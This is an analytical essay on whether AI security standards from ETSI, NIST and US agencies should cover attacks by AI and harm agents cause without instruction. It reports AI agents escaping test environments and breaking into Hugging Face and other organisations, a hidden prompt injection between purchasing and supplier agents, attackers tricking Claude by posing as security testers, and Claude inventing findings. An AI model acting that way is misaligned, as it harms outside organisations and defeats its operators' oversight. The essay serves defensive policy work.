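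An attack may also be over before anyone responds. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that experts at a NIST workshop warned, as a concern rather than a measured finding, that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can react. For example, a security team that reads its alerts every morning might catch an intruder who needs four days to find the database, but not one that needs an hour.

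The third change is in who can attack. A risk assessment might leave out a former employee with a grudge because he can't write the program he would need to break in. If an AI system can write it for him, the assessment should include him.

### AI against any organisation, and AI against AI

Defences against crimes such as the voice fraud on the energy company belong in general security standards at least as much as in a standard for AI systems, because the victim needn't use any AI. The case for covering AI attackers in a standard for AI systems is stronger when their target is also an AI system.

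Besides break-ins and disguised malware, this category includes attacks between AI agents that deal with each other. Suppose a company's purchasing agent asks several suppliers' agents for quotes, and one supplier's agent hides in its quote an instruction to reveal the rival bids. This is indirect prompt injection, like the instruction a candidate hides in a CV. But the supplier's agent can read the reply, reword the instruction and try again, and it can do this with a thousand purchasing agents in one afternoon. The purchasing agent can't ignore the quote, because reading quotes is its job.

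The supplier may also be innocent, because a criminal may have hijacked its agent. The agent is then the target of one attack and the source of another, so the case fits poorly in a list that separates attacks on AI from attacks by AI.

### ETSI's threat ontology

ETSI began its work on definitions because "there is no common understanding of what constitutes an attack on AI", according to AI Standards Hub's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*. ETSI published the first version as a group report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022), and extended it in March 2025 as the technical specification TS 104 050.

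The starting point is a taxonomy, a tree in which every link means "is a kind of". Forgery is a kind of manipulation, which is a kind of threat. A tree like this can't easily show that one attack prepares for another. For example, ETSI says an intruder often has to intercept data before posing as an authorised user, but interception and impersonation are on separate branches with no link between them.

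An ontology adds other kinds of relation, such as those linking a threat to a weakness in an asset, or a countermeasure to the vulnerability it addresses. Each statement has a subject, a verb and an object, as in "threat agent enacts threat", and a reader can also follow it in reverse. The example of the supplier's hijacked agent needs two statements, "the criminal hijacks the supplier's agent" and "the supplier's agent deceives the purchasing agent". The supplier's agent is the object of the first and the subject of the second.

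TS 104 050 requires modelling an AI agent in "adversarial mode" as a specialised threat agent, which has the general attributes of a threat agent plus a data model and the abilities to observe, react and learn. Unlike a simple virus, which repeats the same action on every computer, an AI threat agent can detect that a defence stopped it and change the attack. ETSI sensibly adds that intelligence doesn't help if an attack can be carried out in only one way and the defence stops it. The model therefore matters most for attacks with endless variants, such as prompt injection.

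ETSI groups attacks on AI by whether they make a model do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. Disguising a program to fool a malware detector is an example of the first, poisoning a model's training data is an example of the second, and stealing training data through a model's answers is an example of the third.

One weakness of the ontology is that observing, reacting and learning distinguish an AI attacker from a virus but not from a competent human intruder, who does all three. Advocates of this view care about differences in speed, scale and cost. ETSI discusses speed and scale in the text, but neither is an attribute in its model. A company could use the ontology to describe an attack by an AI system, but not to work out how its defences should differ from those against a skilled human.

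### The assumption that AI is narrow

ETSI limits the ontology to "weak AI", software that performs specific, predefined reasoning tasks. It explains that many people see general intelligence, a single machine able to learn any task that a person can, as the ultimate aim of AI. It then considers what would happen if AI came closer to "independent sentience", and concludes that "this is likely to be decades away at least". This explanation conflates general intelligence with sentience. A system doesn't have to be sentient to do many kinds of work, and it needs neither sentience nor the full range of human abilities to carry out an attack.

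As of late 2026, the limit that ETSI based on the forecast no longer fits the systems in use, although the forecast could still be right about sentience and experts disagree about when general intelligence will arrive. In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) describes agents that pursue a goal autonomously, take "a range of discretionary actions" with software tools, and work on long tasks with limited supervision. Such work does not resemble a specific, predefined task. The guidance attributes the new problems mainly to the agents' autonomy and their "advanced cyber capabilities".

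ETSI's definitions don't cover such agents. ETSI defines narrow AI as applying intelligence to only one context, such as speech recognition, and general AI as matching people at any intellectual task. An agent that can program, write emails and search a network, but is worse than people at other things, fits neither definition. ETSI kept much of the 2022 text in the new version, so the assumption may predate 2025. Most of the model doesn't depend on it. An agent that can do many things still observes, reacts and learns, so ETSI could drop the limit without changing the relations in the model.

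ETSI's general cybersecurity committee had already gone further a month before the ontology was published. Its *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and protocols; Part 1* (2025), or TS 102 165-1, sets out a method for analysing risks to any computer system and lists AI agents among the forms a threat agent can take. It also distinguishes the threat source, who wants the attack and benefits from it, from the threat actor, who carries it out. According to a note, an AI system could be both. The definitions still refer only to persons and organisations, so here too the committee seems to have added AI to an older text.

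### A risk calculation with and without AI

Analysts can use the ETSI method to check whether an AI attacker changes the result of a risk assessment. Risk is the likelihood of an attack multiplied by its impact, each on a scale from 1 to 3. To find the likelihood, the analyst first adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment that the attack requires. The total, which is higher for harder attacks, gives a rating from "Basic" to "Beyond High". The analyst then combines this rating with the threat level, which depends on the attacker's capability and motivation.

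Suppose somebody with very modest skills and resources wants to copy the hospital's tumour model by finding an unknown flaw in the software on its server. ETSI calls this "little" capability, and combined with "medium" motivation it gives a low threat level. The hospital rates the impact as medium, or 2. The table applies ETSI's points and its rules for combining them to illustrative answers.

| | Person alone | Same person with AI, counted as standard equipment | Same person with AI, counted as bespoke equipment |
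|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to two months: 7 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Bespoke: 7 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 15 |
| Rating | Moderate | Basic | Moderate |
| Likelihood | Unlikely: 1 | Likely: 3 | Unlikely: 1 |
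| Risk | 2, minor | 6, critical | 2, minor |

If the hospital considers only the person acting without AI, the risk is minor, and ETSI sees "no primary need" for countermeasures. If it counts AI as standard equipment, the risk is critical, and the hospital should give reducing it the highest priority. The rating depends on how much time the AI saves. If the attack took two weeks, the total would be 9 and the risk would still be critical, but if it took a month, the total would be 11 and the risk would be major, the class between minor and critical.

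The last column is there because ETSI tells analysts to count the work of developing training data for AI and applying it to the target as bespoke equipment, even if the software runs on an ordinary computer. This adds 7 points, which cancel most of the 9 that the AI saved. The instruction is reasonable for an attacker who has to train a model for the job, but an attacker who rents a finished general-purpose model develops no training data, so an analyst could argue that it doesn't apply. An analyst who followed it without thinking would conclude that a capable AI makes no difference to the hospital's risk.

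Other parts of the method work in the opposite direction. In a fully automated attack, the analyst can rate motivation as "very high" because the software's only purpose is to attack. Even with bespoke equipment, the threat level then rises to moderate, the attack becomes "possible" and the risk is major. An analyst could reach the same class by raising the human attacker's capability because he has AI. The table leaves his capability unchanged because the AI has already reduced the time and expertise he needs, and ETSI doesn't explain how to avoid counting the same help twice.

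ETSI also raises the impact score for repeated attacks, by one point for a moderate number and two for a large number, up to the maximum of 3. If the AI tries many times, this alone turns the minor risk in the last column into a major one. The ontology's claim that AI leaves the impact unchanged is compatible with this only if the claim refers to a single attack and the analyst counts scale separately.

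ETSI gives no points for attack times of up to a day, so a ten-minute intrusion gets the same score for time as one that takes all day, even though a security team that reads its alerts each morning is more likely to catch the slower one while it is still under way.

The AI changes which countermeasures take priority more than it changes what kinds are needed. Suppose the hospital takes the server off the public internet, so that an attacker needs more than a month of access to the internal network. The opportunity is then rated "difficult", which scores 10 points, and the time score goes back up to 7. With AI as standard equipment, the total is 23, so the attack is very unlikely and the risk is minor again. The hospital could have done the same against a human attacker, but it would have had little reason to spend the money.

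ETSI's method also has a rule, taken from its work on quantum computers, for attacks that nobody can carry out yet. The analyst adds the time an asset has to stay secure, the time needed to replace its protection and the time needed to develop trust in the replacement. If the sum is longer than the time until somebody can break the present protection, the risk is critical regardless of the points. For example, a hospital might need to keep its model secret for three years, and need one year to replace the protection and six months to trust the new one. The sum is 4.5 years, so if the hospital expects AI systems to be able to break in within two years, it should act now. The rule would let a company plan for AI attackers more capable than today's, but the result depends on a forecast of their progress, and ETSI's own forecast of "decades away" shows how uncertain such forecasts are.

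### The NIST Cyber AI Profile

NIST treats attacks by AI as a separate subject in a draft written with MITRE, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft has three focus areas, called Secure, Defend and Thwart, which are close to the three aims that ETSI's group adopted in 2019.

Secure covers protecting the AI systems an organisation uses. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives the examples of power grids that balance loads with AI and customer service departments that use it for first contact with customers. Defend covers using AI to improve an organisation's own security, and Thwart covers resisting attacks that use AI. NIST draws the three as overlapping circles. An AI attack on an AI system would belong where Secure and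 Thwart overlap, and the fraud against the energy company in Thwart alone.

The profile follows the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of results that a security programme should achieve. It contains guidelines, so a company can use it to set priorities but doesn't have to meet any requirement in it. Three outcomes from the Framework illustrate what attention to AI attackers can add to ordinary practice, though the examples are not NIST's:

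- An organisation should identify the threats it faces. Ordinary practice might list criminal gangs and dishonest staff. With AI attackers in mind, the list would also include people who previously lacked the skill, and other companies' agents that exchange messages with its own.
- Staff should receive security training. Many courses teach people to look for clumsy spelling in fraudulent emails, which is poor advice if a language model wrote the email. The energy company's employee would have needed a rule to call back on a known number before paying, however familiar the voice sounded.
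- An organisation should contain incidents. If a manager has to approve the isolation of a server, a fast attack may finish while she is asleep. The organisation could decide in advance which servers software may disconnect without asking, and accept that it will sometimes disconnect one for no reason.

All of these measures are also useful against threats other than AI. A callback rule also stops a human impersonator, and automatic isolation also stops a fast-spreading conventional virus. Thwart can add a reason to give these measures higher priority.

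The draft is still preliminary. NIST published it on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. Megas and colleagues invited comments to shape the "next and final version", but the National Law Review expected an initial public draft next. Neither seems to have appeared by November 2026.

### The objection that it doesn't matter who attacks

Many security specialists would reply that a standard should specify what a system has to withstand without naming the attacker. If a flaw lets an intruder copy a hospital's AI model, the hospital has to fix the flaw no matter who finds it first.

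ETSI's own ontology contains some of the best arguments for this objection. ETSI doesn't expect AI to give attackers new points of entry, except where they use AI to attack weaknesses in AI components. It also notes that if an attack with AI fails, a sufficiently motivated attacker may still be able to carry it out by hand. A company that defended itself only against the AI version would still be vulnerable to the manual one.

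A requirement that depends on the attacker is also hard to apply, because the victim may not be able to tell from its records whether a person or an AI system was responsible. An assessor who confirms that the server limits requests still can't check that the limit works against AI attackers in particular. Any description of an AI attacker would also soon be out of date, as ETSI's restriction to predefined tasks already is.

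These points count more against separate provisions for AI attackers than against naming them in the scope. ETSI's method already requires analysts to identify threat agents and judge how capable and motivated each one is, so the attacker's identity has always helped determine which measures are worthwhile. The hospital would have rated its risk as minor if it had considered only an unaided person. Naming AI attackers in the scope is justified if they change which familiar measures take priority. Adding new provisions also requires identifying a measure that is necessary against an AI attacker and wasn't already necessary against a person.

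## The view that harm an AI causes without instruction belongs in the scope

Some people want security standards to cover harm that an AI causes without instruction, as well as attacks it carries out for a person or group that wants the damage. In 2026 several AI companies reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, with no criminal behind the break-ins. A standard whose threat analysis begins with who might want to do harm could miss such cases, even if it names every kind of human and AI attacker.

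### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack on its systems that had lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when the attack took place. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) on 26 August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

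Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The tests were misconfigured, so human error played a part.

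Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, lists Google and Meta among the other companies whose models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. He adds that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. That is weak evidence, because it is a guess about unnoticed escapes.

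The confirmed cases show that agents can attack a stranger's computers without being told to. They are weaker evidence about the agents most companies use, because they come from tests of very capable models, and at least some of the agents had been given hacking tasks. A shop's chatbot that can only look up orders, for example, doesn't pose the same danger.

There is less evidence about ordinary companies. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* quotes Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who expects breaches of a company's own policies, rather than malicious attacks, to cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. But his figure includes oversharing of information and unacceptable use as well as "misguided AI behavior", so a company can't tell from it how often its agents will misbehave.

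### The case for covering uninstructed actions

In the 2019 announcement, which Security Informed reprinted, ETSI foresaw machines acting against those who rely on them, "either by design or as a result of malicious intent". That wording doesn't quite fit the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face wasn't relying on OpenAI's agents and there is no sign that OpenAI built them to attack the company or wanted them to.

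After a break-in, an organisation has much the same work to do whatever the cause. It has to find out what the intruder saw or changed, replace exposed passwords, and tell customers if their data leaked. NIST's guide to handling incidents, SP 800-61, uses a definition from US law, under which a cybersecurity incident is an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority". The definition doesn't mention an attacker, so a standard that covered only deliberate attacks would be narrower than the definition many American security teams already use.

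The victim may also have to respond before it knows the cause. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. If one standard covered attacks and another covered malfunctions, a company in that position would have to respond without knowing which one applied.

Operators have a similar reason to treat the two together, because limits on an agent's permissions help against both. Security agencies have already given advice on this basis. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on adopting agentic AI. The AI company TinyFish quotes the guidance's advice to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to plan deployments accordingly, which applies even to operators that no attacker targets.

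Some uninstructed actions also look more like attacks than like ordinary faults. An agent that meets an obstacle may try one way around it after another, and NIST, NSA and CISA expect highly capable agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities frequently. An estimate of how often a lock will fail by accident does not account for an agent that tries all the other doors, but security specialists are used to planning for that kind of behavior.

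If security standards leave out harm that an AI causes without instruction, other documents may not cover it either. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) argues that existing incident response frameworks, such as SP 800-61, don't adequately address "uncontrollable abnormal behavior" in AI. It warns that a company that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down far more than it needs to.

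### The case for leaving them to safety standards

Opponents of this view argue that if nobody attacked, the harm came from a fault in how somebody designed, trained or set up the system, and that safety standards exist to deal with such faults.

Analysts who use ETSI's risk method have to rate an attacker's capability and motivation. Such ratings make little sense for the agent that deletes the training data to free disk space, because it has no motive to harm the company. Safety engineers instead list the ways a system could do harm, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. For an agent, that might mean changing its training or narrowing its task, but a company's security team often controls neither.

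Safety engineers can also make better use of failure rates than security engineers can. McGregor (2026) notes in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that accidents involving self-driving cars could rise even if the cars become safer per mile, because companies are putting more of them on the road. McGregor, who heads the Responsible AI Collaborative and works on a database of AI incidents, wants to track harm from AI relative to how much people use it. A developer could similarly count uninstructed actions per thousand tasks and see whether a new model does better. A rate like this is less informative about attacks, since an attacker who finds one method that works will repeat it.

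It would also be hard to limit the scope. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, lists malfunctions including false statements, failures in critical infrastructure and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions. It also lists reward hacking, in which a system achieves a high score without doing the task properly. A network security specialist can do little to help a user whom a chatbot has flattered into a delusion. If EN 304 223 covered every kind of malfunction, it would become a general product-safety standard, and its drafters would need different expertise.

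McGregor also says that companies cooperate on vulnerabilities because this makes everyone's products more secure, while accident data is politically harder to collect. Companies need that data to improve their products, but it also raises questions of product liability. A single reporting scheme for vulnerabilities and accidents could make companies less willing to share information about attacks, although McGregor doesn't claim that it would.

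These arguments work well against covering all malfunctions, but less well against covering an agent that breaks into somebody's server. A drafter could include only uninstructed actions that breach the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system, whoever owns it. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the flattering chatbot. Safety engineers would still have to work out why the agents carried out the attack.

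### How the US agencies drew the line

NIST, NSA and CISA used a different test in their guidance of 16 October 2026, based on whether an agent broke the limits its operator had set. They define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and they must serve to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An incident can occur in development, testing or use, and counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

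"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. In a footnote, the agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection or from a model with an intentional backdoor. The instruction came from an attacker, so the event belongs with other attacks even though the operator never wanted it.

A second footnote compares the new term with the older definition of a cybersecurity incident. An AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. A control incident can also happen without any breach of computer security, for example if an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery that it has no permission to move. The table applies both definitions to some examples:

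| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | "SI control incident"? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| A thief copies a model with a stolen password | Yes | No, because no agent acted |
| A purchasing agent reveals rival bids because of an instruction hidden in a quote | Yes | No, because an attacker directed it |
| An agent makes a large payment outside its task | Not necessarily | Yes |
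| An agent deletes the only copy of the training data to free disk space | Arguable, because it had permission to delete files | Only if the operator had at least implicitly ruled this out |
| A chatbot gives a patient wrong advice | No | No, unless the operator had told it not to give medical advice |

McGregor applies similar reasoning to misuse. If somebody gets a company's model to serve a request it is not supposed to serve, he counts that as a security incident. In both cases, what counts as an incident depends on the company's own rules. This gives drafters a clearer boundary than "harm", because an assessor can often look up what the operator allowed.

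One drawback is that a company that sets strict limits will record more control incidents than one that lets its agents do almost anything. The word "implicit" partly addresses this, since any sensible company would object to an agent deleting the company's only copy of its data. But the word also leaves room to argue afterward about what the operator would have wanted.

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose the instruction hidden in the supplier's quote asks only for the rival bids, and the purchasing agent breaks into the finance department's server to get them. The agencies don't treat actions that result from prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, which suggests that this is an attack, but one could argue that the agent itself chose the worst part, the break-in. A careless request from an employee who is neither the operator nor an adversary is also hard to classify,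 because the agent's response is "uninstructed" on a literal reading even though the agent did exactly what the employee asked.

The agencies seem to have anticipated misconfigured tests. Their examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error, so a tester's mistake doesn't automatically excuse the agent. It is less clear what should happen if the mistake is in the instructions. If a tester means to give an agent a practice target but enters a real company's address, the agent that breaks in has arguably followed its instructions.

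The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for developers and testers of highly capable agents, although they say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA emphasizes a narrower group, agents "with reduced safeguards" that developers haven't yet deployed and other high-risk systems that aren't public. This focus matches the circumstances of the summer's incidents, but it limits how far the guidance can serve as a model for EN 304 223, which has to suit a ten-person company with a chatbot as well as OpenAI.

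### NIST's plan for separate guidance

NIST is considering a related distinction for its general advice on incidents. At the workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories. In the first, AI is the "object" because somebody attacks it, for instance by poisoning its data or stealing the model. In the second, AI is the "subject" because its misuse or malfunction causes harm. They planned to start with separate work on each.

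NIST published IR 8621, its report on the workshop, on 2 November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people took part, and NIST plans to update SP 800-61. MeriTalk reports that the update may have a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines and expects the scope to change as it receives comments.

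The May proposal was made before the attack on Hugging Face became public, and its categories do not fit the attack well. The first category covers damage to the AI system, to other systems that it enables or creates, and to the information on them. Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's agents, and the agents did not enable or create them. The attack would therefore belong in the second category, alongside false statements and flattery. But a security team at Hugging Face would see an ordinary break-in and look for advice in the first category.

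The second category also combines events that the October guidance separates. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state that uses several accounts with an AI provider to run hacking operations. People direct that attack, so it wouldn't be a control incident. If NIST keeps this division, Part B will have to cover both criminals who use a model as they intended and agents that act in ways nobody wanted. An operator can block a criminal's account, but it can't respond that way when its own agent causes the harm.

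### Organisations harmed by somebody else's agent

The October guidance advises developers on what to do about their agents. Its main audience does not include organisations whose systems those agents have entered. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but readers can check the stated audience in the guidance itself.

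One reply is that the agencies addressed the companies best able to prevent the harm. Hugging Face couldn't have changed how OpenAI ran its tests. The guidance also asks developers to help victims. As the National Law Review explains, developers should notify any party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that weren't its final target. They should also give those parties' response teams timelines of what happened and transcripts, which human intruders almost never give their victims.

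The guidance may also help victims in court. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect its voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. If they are right, a company that suffered a break-in could point to a practice the developer had ignored, though a lawsuit would come too late to limit the damage.

Victims can also use the general guidance on break-ins, but NIST staff have asked whether that is enough. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, notes that SP 800-61 is meant for every organisation's incident team, and that some incidents could involve AI only on the attacker's side. He asks what guidance would suit these teams. That guidance could go in the Thwart part of NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, because a company's defences work the same way whether or not anyone told the agent to attack.

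The reply's main weakness is that a developer can notify a victim only once it knows what its agent has done. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack when OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause. Until the developer knows, the victim has to investigate alone, even though the best evidence may be in the developer's logs. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to include duties to report incidents and preserve evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such contracts help the developer's customers, but a stranger whose server an agent enters usually has no contract with the developer.

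EN 304 223 doesn't fill this gap. It only recommends help for affected entities, and its faulty definition of them may exclude a direct victim. If ETSI corrected the definition and changed "should" to "shall", outsiders would be entitled to help whether an attacker, a design fault or a tester's mistake caused the break-in.

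## Whether an AI attacker calls for different requirements from a human one

Many security specialists hold that attacks by AI call for no new requirements, because the same defences work whoever the attacker is. In April 2026 the UK government sent business leaders an open letter recommending the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* quotes Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as saying that the new AI models were "not finding new attacks", only exposing more vulnerabilities.

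Others reply that many requirements depend on a number, such as how many days a company has to install a patch, and that whoever chose it had human attackers in mind. The government's letter supports them too. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, wrote in the letter that AI was becoming capable of work that once "required rare expertise", at a speed and scale that would have been impossible a year earlier.

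### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

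People chose the targets and made the main decisions, approving the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators had persuaded Claude to take part by pretending to work for security companies testing defences.

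Both sides of the argument can cite this case. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, so familiar defences against them should still have been relevant. But a few people who spend minutes on each decision can attack far more organisations at once than a team doing all the work by hand.

The details of Anthropic's report warrant caution. Anthropic says that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. The report also contains no network addresses or other technical traces that outside security teams could compare with their own records. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Ars Technica, 2025), Goodin quoted specialists who compared the advance to hacking tools that have existed for decades.

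The 80% to 90% figure is particularly hard to check. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so it would have missed any planning or manual work the group did elsewhere. The rate of several operations per second, which Anthropic cites as proof that the model worked autonomously, rules out a person typing but not an ordinary scanning program, which runs even faster. The report also doesn't describe the victims' defences, so readers can't tell whether any break-in got past a measure that would have stopped a human team.

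### Attacks on simulated networks

Simulations show more clearly what a model can do without help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and counts how often a model takes them over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

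The range was easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

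AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months on one, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range's computers had protective software, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

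| Range | Reported | Model | Runs in which it took over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
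| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

On AISI's hardened cyber range, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

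These results don't show that a model can break into any well-defended organisation. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. Nobody watched the network or responded to alarms, and AISI had disabled a built-in Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though no passwords, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

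The missing defenders matter most for the argument about requirements, because an attack of any speed may succeed if it sets off no alarm, and an alarm in the first hour may be enough to stop a 15-hour attack. AISI has a little evidence on alarms from an exercise in which AI agents looked for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems. It reports that one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity. No human team did the same work for comparison, so the result may reflect the product's limits more than anything particular to AI.

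### Rates of improvement and the NCSC's forecast

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by how long a task would take a human expert. AISI timed people on over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the figure between 4.1 and 5.0. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new trend, partly because its longest task takes 12 hours and both models solved nearly all the long ones. To compare models over time, AISI also limits how much text a model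 can process per task, which makes the newest models look weaker than they are.

A doubling time of 4.7 months means the length grows nearly sixfold in a year. It would have more than tripled in the eight months that ETSI and the national organisations took to turn TS 104 223 into a European Standard. A number based on what attackers could do when drafting began might therefore be out of date by publication. This assumes that AI systems that can complete longer tasks in a test are also better at attacking real companies, which AISI says its results don't establish.

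In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks mainly by improving existing methods. The NCSC considered advanced attacks automated from start to finish "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to remain involved. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, so the NCSC had not ruled such attacks out.

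The part about existing methods has held up well. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that, after a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, the NCSC said the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and had no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks differed in their speed, persistence and low cost. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, although some of the increase could be because victims had become more willing to report attacks or more likely to suspect AI.

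The forecast about automation looks weaker. The GTG-1002 campaign fits it, because people approved each major step, but no person directed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so that case fits badly. Help Net Security reports that by December Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

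### Which requirements depend on the attacker's speed

Looking at each requirement separately resolves much of the disagreement. Some prevent an action altogether, while others only delay it or limit how much someone can do in a given period.

| Requirement | Depends on speed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | No | An account without access to the patient records has none, however often somebody tries |
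| Signed components | No | A fake model file needs the developer's secret key, and more guesses don't help in practice |
| Backups that the network can't reach | No | An attacker on the network can't delete them at any speed |
| Patching deadline | Yes | The patch has to be in place before an attacker can exploit the flaw |
| Response time | Yes | Staff have to isolate a server before the attacker has finished |
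| Query limit | Partly | It slows each account, but an attacker may have many accounts |

Signed components are files that carry the developer's cryptographic signature, so that a system can refuse any file whose signature doesn't match. Signature schemes are already designed to resist an attacker with enormous computing power, and an AI attacker is no better at guessing the signing key than any other program. It could still steal the key from a badly protected computer, as a person could.

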